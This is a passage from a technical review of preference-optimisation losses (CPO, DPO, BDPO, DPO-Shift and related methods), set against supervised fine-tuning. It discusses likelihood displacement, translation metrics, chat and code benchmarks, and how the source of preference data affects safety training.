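Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, start from a different fault. DPO's loss on a pair can fall towards zero simply because the rejected output's probability does, even if the chosen output becomes less likely as well. Their remedy, Bounded-DPO (BDPO), replaces the rejected output's probability with a mixture of its current and original values:

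$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} - \beta\, d_{\text{ref}}\right)\right]$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the setting they recommend, the denominator can't drop below half its starting value however unlikely the rejected output becomes, so any further improvement has to come from the chosen output. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives DPO, and setting it to 0 ignores the rejected output.

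This guarantees that the chosen output keeps at least a fraction $1 - \lambda$ of its original probability, as long as the loss never rises above its starting value. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an output that began at 0.4 can't fall below 0.2. The proof covers a single pair. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises above its starting value, and the guarantee then doesn't apply to that pair.

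The formula also implies that the push fades quickly. At the first step, the push is $\lambda$ times as strong as the pull. Once the rejected output has a tenth of its original probability, the push is 9% as strong as the pull. For a 30-token output, that happens when each token has lost about 7% of its probability. On long outputs, BDPO may therefore soon behave much like SFT with a changing weight.

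#### How well did it work?

Cho and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5 models by SFT on the chosen responses, then continued with each loss. They used IFEval, 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. DPO-Positive, another variant, adds a penalty when the chosen output becomes less likely than it was at the start.

| Training | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
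|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on chosen outputs | 23.03 | – | – |
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO + likelihood term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| BDPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

BDPO scored highest in each column, but it beat the next-best loss by less than a point each time. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once and picked the best combination of learning rate and training length for each loss.

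To examine the probabilities more closely, they trained the small model for 100 passes over 1% of the data. DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected outputs. With a likelihood term added, the probability of the chosen outputs approached 100%, but the model moved far from its starting point. BDPO raised the probability of the chosen outputs and lowered that of the rejected ones, with much less overall change. It raised the chosen outputs' probability less than the likelihood term did, which may be a drawback.

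Only one of the three BDPO tests includes a comparison with SFT on the same chosen outputs, and in that test the BDPO model had extra training on top of SFT. Running SFT for just as long would have been fairer. Each model was scored only on the kind of task its training data covered, so these results don't show whether other abilities suffered. Nobody appears to have tried BDPO in translation, where it would also need the frozen reference model that CPO removes.

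### DPO-Shift: trading margin for probability

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, made a simpler change with much the same purpose as ARPO. They blame likelihood displacement on the similarity of the two outputs, and scale down the rejected side by a factor $f$ that is the same for every pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Shift}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - f\,\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

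Setting $f$ to 1 gives DPO. They also tried raising or lowering $f$ steadily during training.

Yang and colleagues proved that the change involves a trade-off between the chosen output's probability and the margin. They compared one small training step of DPO-Shift with one of DPO. Where the gradients of the two outputs point in broadly the same direction, a weaker push against the rejected output lowers the chosen output's probability less. The weaker push also tends to leave a smaller margin. For UltraFeedback pairs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, they calculated that reducing $f$ would help the chosen output in 71.4% of pairs and shrink the margin in 81.7%.

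As predicted, smaller values of $f$ gave the chosen outputs higher probabilities, but the models ranked fewer test pairs correctly relative to the reference model. These are the scores on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4o graded.

| Value of $f$ | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
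| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |

Setting $f$ to 0.8 or 0.9 helped Llama a little, but no fixed value beat DPO for Qwen. At 0.5, both models got clearly worse. The best Qwen score, 7.04, came from raising $f$ from 0.95 to 1 during training, but with this many settings and no repeated runs, one of them could easily come out ahead by luck. When $f$ was set above 1, to 1.05, Llama soon produced unreadable text.

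Protecting the chosen output's probability didn't reliably improve the model's answers. With $f$ at 0.95, perplexity on the chosen test responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO, so a typical token had a probability of about 0.22 instead of 0.05. Yet the MT-Bench score at that setting was no higher than DPO's for either model. Yang and colleagues also had a language model compare answers from DPO and DPO-Shift, and DPO-Shift usually won with $f$ near 1. But they gave the judge the chosen response and told it to consider how close each answer came to it, which favours a method designed to stay close to that response.

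No SFT model was trained on the chosen outputs. The SFT models scored 5.64 and 5.88 on MT-Bench, but they were trained on a different dataset, UltraChat. The evaluation went beyond the training objective, but it didn't test an independent ability such as maths or use a measure like BLEU.

#### How weak should the push be?

ARPO, BDPO and DPO-Shift all make the push away from the rejected output weaker than the pull toward the chosen one. Razin and colleagues show formally that giving the chosen output more weight than the rejected one can reduce displacement, but the best ratio differed between experiments. BDPO with $\lambda$ at 0.5 and DPO-Shift with $f$ at 0.5 both start with a push half as strong as the pull, and BDPO's push then weakens further. A value of 0.5 worked best for BDPO on IFEval and GSM8K but worst for DPO-Shift on MT-Bench. The models and benchmarks differ, so a developer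 would have to tune the factor for each task.

### How much weight should the likelihood term have?

The simplest control is a weight $\alpha$ on CPO's likelihood term, which a developer can adjust without a new loss. *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics* (2024), a study of preference data for translation, includes this weight in its CPO formula. A large $\alpha$ makes CPO behave like SFT, and an $\alpha$ of 0 leaves only the preference term.

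The effect of a given $\alpha$ depends on whether the software sums the likelihood term over tokens or averages it. The figures below show the pull on the chosen output divided by the push on the rejected one, for a 30-token chosen output with a margin of zero and $\beta = 0.1$.

| $\alpha$ | Summed | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 21 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 201 | 7.7 |

Cho and colleagues added a likelihood term with weight $\alpha$ to the DPO loss and plotted the result for a single made-up pair. With $\alpha$ at 0.01 or 0.1, the loss kept DPO's fault of rewarding a low rejected probability almost regardless of the chosen one. It looked reasonable at 1, but at 10 it pushed the model far from its starting point. Because the plots come from a formula with only two probabilities, the best weight may differ in a trained model.

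Yuan and colleagues trained models with weights of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after SFT. A weight of 0.03 gave the best score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark. Its win rate against GPT-4, corrected for answer length, was 26.1%, compared with 24.3% for plain DPO. The uncorrected win rate was 21.9% for both. They report results only for the best weight, so we can't tell whether a higher one would have protected something else while lowering the win rate.

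They stopped at a weight of 0.5 because the weighted likelihood term was then about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. DPO's loss starts at 0.69, so the unweighted term must have been about 1.4. That is a plausible average per token, but far too small for a log-probability summed over a whole chat response. Their software therefore almost certainly averaged over tokens, although their formula doesn't divide by length. The software builds on TRL, which also contains the CPO trainer, so it is more likely that CPO averages too.

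Averaging also means that their best weight, 0.03, could hardly have changed much. For a 300-token response, it adds at most 2% to DPO's initial pull on the chosen output at either of the $\beta$ values they considered, 0.01 and 0.1.

Yuan and colleagues' own loss, Hybrid-DPO, instead strengthens the contrast on some pairs. It matches DPO's loss when the reference model already ranks a pair correctly, but otherwise drops the reference and becomes CPO's preference term, so training keeps pushing the model until it prefers the chosen output. Hybrid-DPO raised the length-corrected win rate to 28.8%. If negative starting margins cause CPO's lexical losses, Hybrid-DPO would keep the part of CPO that causes them. The comparison included neither SFT on the same chosen outputs nor a lexical metric.

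In translation, the closest evidence comes from Berger and colleagues' study of company terminology. They weighted the SFT terms in the loss and reported chrF for every run, with SFT on the same post-edits for comparison.

| Further training | Weight on SFT terms | chrF | Term accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT baseline) | – | 73.5 | 53.7% |
| SFT + term-only SFT | 1 | 73.2 | 55.8% |
| SFT + preference loss | 1 | 72.2 | 54.6% |
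| SFT + term-only preference loss | 10 | 73.5 | 55.6% |
| All four losses | 10 | 73.0 | 56.3% |

The full preference loss with a weight of 1 lowered chrF by 1.3 points. With a weight of 10 and a preference loss on the terms alone, chrF didn't fall, and accuracy was nearly as high as with the two kinds of SFT. But Berger and colleagues changed the weight and the losses together, so either could have prevented the drop. Restricting the contrast to the words that matter is still appealing, because the model learns the rest of the sentence by imitation. It only works when someone can identify those words in advance, for example with a terminology dictionary.

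A limited search found no study that varies only $\alpha$ in CPO and reports both neural and lexical metrics for translation. The public ALMA pairs would make this experiment inexpensive. Researchers could train CPO with $\alpha$ set to 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, and compare it with ARPO and with SFT on the same chosen outputs, using the same number of steps throughout. If some value of $\alpha$ kept most of CPO's CometKiwi gain while chrF stayed at SFT's level, a new loss would be unnecessary. If chrF recovered only as the CometKiwi gain disappeared, changing $\alpha$ would just move the model between CPO and SFT, and ARPO would be worth its added complexity only if it achieved a better trade-off between the two metrics than every CPO setting.

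## Does the same pattern appear outside translation?

Only part of the pattern carries over. In chat and reasoning tasks, as in translation, training against the rejected output often improves on SFT on the chosen outputs alone. But the side effects seem to differ, because outside translation SFT is often the method that lowers scores on unrelated tests.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns DPO, which has a reference model but lacks CPO's likelihood term. The results may therefore not transfer to CPO, which improved ALMA on data where DPO did not.

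### The same chosen outputs, with and without a contrast

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran the closest match to the translation experiments in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter chat model that had gone through SFT but not preference training. For each prompt, they took five responses of different quality and ranked them with a reward model. The prompts came from two public datasets, UltraFeedback (about 42,000) and Open Assistant 2 (about 4,600).

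The paper is mainly about the choice of data, but it also compares objectives. One model was trained further with SFT on the best responses. Another was trained using DPO, with the best response as the chosen option and the worst as the rejected one. A third was trained using "online" DPO, which keeps the same chosen responses but takes the rejected ones from the model during training. MMLU tests knowledge of many school and university subjects, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The scores are averages of three runs.

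| Data | Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None (starting model) | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| UltraFeedback | SFT on best | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| UltraFeedback | DPO, best over worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Online DPO | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| Open Assistant 2 | SFT on best | 18.7 | 60.4 | 71.5 | 46.9 | 78.7 |
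| Open Assistant 2 | DPO, best over worst | 20.9 | 62.8 | 72.3 | 48.4 | 78.4 |
| Open Assistant 2 | Online DPO | 19.0 | 60.6 | 71.8 | 47.5 | 78.6 |

With UltraFeedback, ordinary DPO beat SFT on all five benchmarks. AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, is probably the closest of the five to what the reward model scores, and on it SFT gained 23.1 points and DPO gained 23.8. The rejected responses helped more on the other tests, adding 3.2 points on MMLU and 5.1 on TruthfulQA. In translation out of English, by contrast, the rejected outputs raised the score used to pick the pairs but lowered BLEU and chrF.

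SFT lowered the starting model's MMLU and IFEval scores with both datasets. DPO raised its MMLU score with both, but lowered its IFEval score by two points with Open Assistant 2.

#### Why online DPO behaves like SFT

Online DPO scored much closer to SFT than ordinary DPO did on most of these tests. Pan and colleagues explain this with a theorem. When $\beta$ is small, DPO pulls towards every chosen output and pushes away from every rejected one with nearly the same weight. If the rejected outputs are random samples of what the model currently writes, the pushes cancel on average:

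$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 0$$

This follows because probabilities sum to one, so a model can't make all of its own outputs less likely at once. That leaves the term that makes the chosen outputs more likely, which is SFT, and a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model.

The theorem may help explain why DPO destroyed the model in the X-ALMA translation experiments while SFT did not, even though the rejected output was always the model's own translation. The rejected translations stayed fixed throughout training, so once the model had changed, they no longer represented what it wrote, and the pushes away from them no longer had to cancel out. This explanation is an inference, but researchers could test it by regenerating the rejected translations during training and checking whether the damage disappears.

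### Small models and code

There is less reason to use the rejected output when the model is small. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters, to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. The chosen output was the correct label and the rejected output was the wrong one.

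SFT reached 89.87% accuracy, DPO alone 89.46%, and SFT followed by DPO 90.05%. Each figure comes from one run, and Feng and Yang picked the best epoch using the same 40,430 question pairs they report accuracy on. SFT followed by DPO got about 73 more of those pairs right than SFT alone.

The objectives are also almost the same on this task. The loss that Feng and Yang print has no reference model, so it is the same as CPO's preference term. With only two labels, SFT's loss is $-\log\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. The preference term is $-\log\sigma(\beta z)$, the same function with $z$ scaled by $\beta$. Likelihood displacement can't happen either, because there is no third label to gain the lost probability.

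Feng and Yang's other task is more relevant to translation. GPT-2 received the first three lines of a Shakespeare sonnet and had to write the rest. Shakespeare's lines were always the chosen output and the model's attempt the rejected one, much as in the translation run where human references were always chosen. They scored the results with chrF.

| Preference pairs | Best chrF | Change from SFT |
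|---|---|---|
| 97, from sonnets used in SFT | 41.94 | +0.19 |
| 65, from unseen sonnets | 41.74 | +0.28 |
| 325, from the same 65 unseen sonnets | 41.46 | 0 |

The first two gains are too small to trust, since an SFT model's chrF varied with a standard deviation of 0.28 when only the random seed for generation changed. In the last row, the best score came before any preference training, and Feng and Yang describe that run as collapsing. That result resembles the fall in chrF in translation, but the model was tiny and the evaluation set had 12 poems.

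#### When the chosen output may not be the best one

Code is a different kind of test because a program can check some of the results. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) built six tasks from APPS, a set of programming problems. Three concern correctness, security and "code smells" (signs of poor design), where they believe an objectively best answer can be verified. The other three concern efficiency, complexity and conciseness, where there may be a better solution than the chosen one.

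The first experiment tracked log-probabilities in three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, using 2,500 training pairs for correctness and for efficiency. SFT raised the probability of the chosen programs. DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected programs, even when it followed SFT.

They predicted from this that SFT would be enough when the best answer is verifiable, and that DPO after SFT would help when it isn't. They report that experiments on the six tasks supported both predictions. They reason that the model improves if the lost probability moves to a program that is faster than the chosen one, and gets worse if it moves to one that fails the tests.

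But a programming problem usually has many correct solutions, so the program that gains probability might also pass. Verifiability alone therefore doesn't determine whether displacement is harmful. Translation also has many acceptable answers and no proof that any one is best, so by this account contrastive training after supervised fine-tuning should help.

Yin and colleagues also propose a loss that mixes SFT and DPO, shifting weight toward DPO as the chosen output becomes more likely. In a translation model that already gives good translations high probability, this loss would therefore start with much of its weight on DPO, which did badly on ALMA. CPO instead keeps the weight on its likelihood term constant.

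#### Does a benchmark gain survive rewording?

Small gains on instruction-following tests may make little difference to users. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends IFEval to 541 groups of ten similar prompts. Some prompts reword the original, some add a harmless extra instruction, and others change a detail such as the required word count. A model gets credit for a group only if it passes all ten.

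GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original test, but its score fell by 18.3% in relative terms on the stricter one. Gemma 3 27B rose from 17th to 7th in the rankings. DPO's three-point IFEval lead over SFT in Pan and colleagues' experiment might therefore shrink, disappear or grow on a stricter test. Dong and colleagues explored several ways to improve reliability, including training, but generating several answers and filtering them worked best.

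### Can a pair help when its chosen output is weak?

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for using the rejected output. It proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two outputs, the "delta", even if neither is as good as what the model already writes. SFT should fail on such pairs because it can only imitate the chosen output, which is worse than the model's own.

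The researchers filtered UltraFeedback to remove responses generated by models about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger, then trained two Llama 3 chat models on the remaining data. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | SFT on chosen | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT made the model substantially worse, while DPO on the same pairs improved it slightly. In another test, Geng and colleagues used the 8B model's own responses as the chosen outputs and the 3B model's as the rejected ones. SFT on the 8B model's own responses lowered its average to 62.7, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.3. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2, so the gain depended on which model's responses were preferred.

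#### Learning past the chosen output

A simpler experiment shows how far training on a contrast can move a model beyond its data. Geng and colleagues counted the bold section headings in a model's responses and trained the model to prefer responses with more of them.

| Training | Headings per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
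| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

No training response in the third row had more than three headings, but the model began turning almost every word into a heading. Geng and colleagues count this as a success because they had defined more headings as better. It also clearly illustrates how a contrastive loss could cause side effects. If chosen translations differ slightly in style from rejected ones, the model may exaggerate that difference well beyond anything in the chosen set.

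#### A cheaper recipe for a chat model

Geng and colleagues then tested the idea at a realistic scale. The standard preference data for Tülu 3 uses responses from strong models, judged by GPT-4o. They kept its prompts but replaced every pair, using a small model's response as the chosen one and an even smaller model's response as the rejected one. They needed no judge because they assumed that the larger model was better. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

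| Preference data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Score of the model that wrote the chosen outputs | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | several strong models | 63.0 |

Training on the best small-model data worked as well as training on the original data. The same recipe also raised another starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's own standard data.

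The 3B Qwen model is weaker than Tülu only on average. It scored 63.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, where Tülu had scored 31.2, so Tülu could have improved at maths by imitation. The 1.5B Qwen model is better evidence because it scored 66.2 on GSM8K, well below Tülu's 76.0, yet training on its responses raised Tülu's score to 79.8.

#### Why might this work?

Geng and colleagues proved a version of the idea for logistic regression, a simple model that sorts points into two classes. A student learns to prefer the labels of a better teacher over those of a worse one. On average, each update moves its parameters in the direction

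$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the parameters of the better and worse teachers. The better teacher's parameters point closer to the correct answer, so the difference always has some component in the right direction, even if both teachers are bad. It also contains their errors, but in a model with many parameters, those errors rarely line up with the student's own.

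If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs would help the student once the model has more than 2,000 parameters. Training has to stop in time, because the student eventually learns the teachers' errors. The proof makes the result less surprising, but a language model is far more complicated than the model in the proof, so it doesn't show that the result will hold for any particular dataset.

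It didn't hold for DPO in the StalePO translation experiment, where the chosen outputs were also mostly worse than the model's own.

### Is the quality of the chosen output more important?

Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen response matters most, which looks like the opposite conclusion. Their best evidence comes from UltraFeedback datasets in which they varied the chosen response's reward separately from the gap between the chosen and rejected responses.

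| What changed | Change in reward | Gain on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Better chosen responses, large gap | 2.2 | 8.7 |
| Better chosen responses, small gap | 3.0 | 7.1 |
| Wider gap, better chosen responses | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Wider gap, slightly worse chosen responses | 3.2 | 0.8 |

The first two rows hold the gap roughly constant, and the last two use identical chosen responses within each comparison. Improving the chosen response by one reward point raised the AlpacaEval score by two to four points, while widening the gap by one point raised it by less than one.

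Geng and colleagues found that the quality gap between chosen and rejected outputs and the quality of the chosen outputs both matter, up to a point. They built 21 datasets, one from each pairing of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale scored by GPT-4o, then levelled off. The chosen outputs needed to be roughly as good as the starting model's own, but improving them further added little.

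#### Do the two studies conflict?

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Both used the same starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, DPO with low-quality chosen responses and the worst rejected ones still raised AlpacaEval from 12.7 to 25.8 and GSM8K from 76.8 to 79.3, which fits Geng and colleagues' delta learning hypothesis. Geng and colleagues also agree that much worse chosen outputs limit the gain, as the results with the 1.5B Qwen model show.

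Some of the remaining difference comes from how the two studies measured performance. Pan and colleagues rely mainly on AlpacaEval, while Geng and colleagues average 11 benchmarks. A gain of 8.7 points on AlpacaEval alone would raise that average by 0.8, so a large gain in Pan and colleagues' results could look like a plateau in Geng and colleagues'. The two teams also used different judges to score quality, so we can't tell whether Pan and colleagues' low-quality responses fell above or below the threshold that Geng and colleagues found.

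The studies disagree about whether the quality of the chosen responses limits how good the trained model's responses can be. Pan and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect a model trained with DPO to write much better responses than the chosen ones. Yet Tülu scored 36.1 on AlpacaEval after training on responses from the 3B Qwen model, which scored 17.8.

Pan and colleagues' own theory allows for this. They show that if the chosen and rejected outputs are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$, fully minimising the DPO loss gives

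$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

When $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected outputs come from the reference model, the formula reduces to the distribution of chosen outputs. They use this case to argue for a ceiling, but note that developers often set $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1. At 0.1, the formula raises the ratio to the tenth power.

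Suppose a model has only two possible outputs, one formal and one informal, and gives each a probability of 0.5. The formal one makes up 60% of chosen outputs and 40% of rejected ones. These are the probabilities of the formal output after training is complete, with $\beta$ set to 0.1.

| Objective | Probability of the formal output |
|---|---|
| SFT on chosen outputs | 60% |
| CPO, likelihood term summed over tokens | 61% |
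| CPO, likelihood term averaged over 30 tokens | 84% |
| DPO | over 99.9% |

The CPO rows come from applying the formulas to the same made-up case. DPO turns a slight preference into a near certainty, which is useful if formality is a real improvement and harmful if it only reflects who wrote the chosen outputs. CPO's likelihood term keeps the model closer to the mix in the data. Real training stops long before the loss reaches its minimum, so these numbers are not forecasts. They do show why DPO results may exaggerate both the gains and the side effects to expect from CPO.

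#### When better outputs made the model worse

Two of the 21 Qwen datasets lowered Tülu's average score. Both used the 72B model for the chosen outputs and a 14B or 32B model for the rejected ones, so even the rejected outputs were much better than Tülu's own. Geng and colleagues saw the log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected outputs fall during training, and suggest that Tülu was learning to avoid good behaviour. In a multi-system translation pool, a reference or a GPT-4 translation could have the same effect when it is the rejected output.

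They also compared DPO with SFT across this family of models. SFT helped only when the model that wrote the chosen outputs was stronger than Tülu, and DPO with chosen outputs from the 3B model improved Tülu more than SFT on outputs from the 72B model. The comparison somewhat favours DPO, because they reported its result with the best rejected model for each chosen model, and Tülu had already gone through SFT on strong data.

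### Does mixing sources harm safety training?

In translation, CPO's side effects depended on the source of the outputs in the candidate pool. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the source of preference data similarly affects safety. They gave six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters the same SFT, then trained each with DPO on pairs from different sources. Each dataset used the same 10,000 safety-related prompts.

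They tested the models on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. They also report a cruder measure based on whether an answer contains stock refusal phrases. The figures below average their results over the six models, and lower is safer.

| Preference pairs | Harmful, judged by GPT-4o | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own outputs, ranked by a reward model | 14% | 54% |
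| Outputs of 11 models, ranked by a reward model | 22% | 36% |
| Outputs of 6 models, ranked by a reward model | 28% | 63% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 26% | 74% |
| GPT-4o chosen, own output rejected | 54% | 77% |
| Larger open model chosen, own output rejected | 55% | 85% |
| Human-chosen output, own output rejected | 57% | 86% |

The least safe models were those trained on pairs that matched a stronger model's output with the model's own, or on pairs that used human-chosen outputs. But these three methods also treated the outside response as better without checking it with a reward model. A GPT-4o response isn't necessarily safer than the alternative, so some pairs may have trained the model to prefer the less safe response. Because the source of the outputs and the method of ranking them changed together, the comparison can't separate their effects.

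The top two rows are the fairer comparison because both use a reward model. GPT-4o judged all six models safer with the self-generated data, but the gap averaged only 8 points, and each model answered just 100 requests. On the refusal-phrase measure, the pool of 11 models did better for five of the six and tied for the sixth. That measure is a poor guide to harm, since a model can decline without using any of the expected phrases, but the disagreement between the two measures makes the advantage of a single-system pool less certain.

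#### Did general ability suffer?

The choice of source made little difference on five general benchmarks, where the same model's averages differed by at most two points. But these models were trained on UltraFeedback prompts, so they are not the ones tested for safety. It is unknown whether the unsafe models kept their general ability.

The averages also hide some opposite changes on individual benchmarks. Mistral 7B v0.3 averaged 50% both with GPT-4o's outputs as the chosen ones and with only its own outputs. With GPT-4o's outputs, it scored lower on MMLU (37% versus 43%) but higher on TruthfulQA (50% versus 39%).

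Pan and colleagues' results also suggest that a model's own outputs can be useful in moderation. When pairs whose rejected responses came from the model made up 10% of the data, AlpacaEval scores rose from 34.5 to 39.4, although TruthfulQA scores fell from 58.6 to 56.7.

#### Was it just a difference in style?

Wang and colleagues suspect that the models learned to recognise the source of a response rather than what made it safe. When the chosen responses came from GPT-4o and the rejected ones from the model itself, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly. When the model generated both responses, they were harder to separate and the loss fell gradually.

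They tried removing three obvious differences from the pairs that used human-chosen outputs. Attacks succeeded 51% of the time before any change, 49% after they matched average length, 60% after they removed formatting marks, and 53% after they matched the responses' relevance to the prompt. None of these features explains the problem by itself, but a combination of subtler features still could. The classifier result suggests that such features exist, but it doesn't show that DPO used them.

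Making the preferred and rejected outputs more alike is not always safer. Wang and colleagues found the best results at a moderate level of separability, and Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment showed that training on very similar pairs can make a model refuse less often.

### Self-generated refusals in the Index model

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model from the video company Bilibili, which chose a single-system approach for a practical reason. To teach the model to refuse unsafe requests, the developers considered using either refusals written by people or refusals the model itself wrote when given a system prompt to refuse as the chosen outputs.

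The developers adopted the self-generated refusals. According to the report, the model gave the human-written refusals very low probability, and training towards them made it refuse too often and lose other abilities. This resembles the problem with human references in translation, but the report gives only an example pair, with no refusal rates or benchmark scores for the two versions, so others can't check the size of the effect. It is evidence of what one team decided, and perhaps of what its developers saw during testing.

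The explanation is also incomplete. Negative starting margins can't be the cause here, because Li and colleagues used DPO. If human-written refusals did cause the damage, a more likely reason is that improbable tokens produce large gradients. In that case, SFT on the same refusals might have had the same problem.

The report compares the final DPO model with the SFT model before it. On an in-house test scored out of 3, the average rose from 2.295 to 2.318. Writing improved most, while knowledge fell from 2.218 to 2.123. The report doesn't include a model given further SFT on the chosen outputs, so these changes can't be attributed to the contrast with rejected outputs.

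### How much carries over to translation?

The chat experiments support the claim that a rejected output can contain information that SFT doesn't use. Pan and colleagues' comparison is especially useful because the chosen responses were the same and each result averages three runs. It can't be used to predict the size of CPO's gain because it tested only DPO.

These comparisons offer much weaker evidence about the fall in lexical scores. MMLU and GSM8K measure whether an answer is right, so a model could change its wording completely without affecting its score. BLEU and chrF would register that change. The lack of a similar fall in chat models therefore doesn't mean that their style stayed the same. Apart from the sonnet experiment, none of these comparisons measured overlap with a human text.

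In the safety results, as in the translation results, the source of the outputs can matter more than their apparent quality. But Wang and colleagues did not run SFT on each set of chosen outputs, so they can't separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the pool. If SFT on GPT-4o's responses also left the models unsafe, those responses would be bad targets for safety training. If only DPO left them unsafe, the cause would be the combination of objective and pool, as it seems to be in translation.
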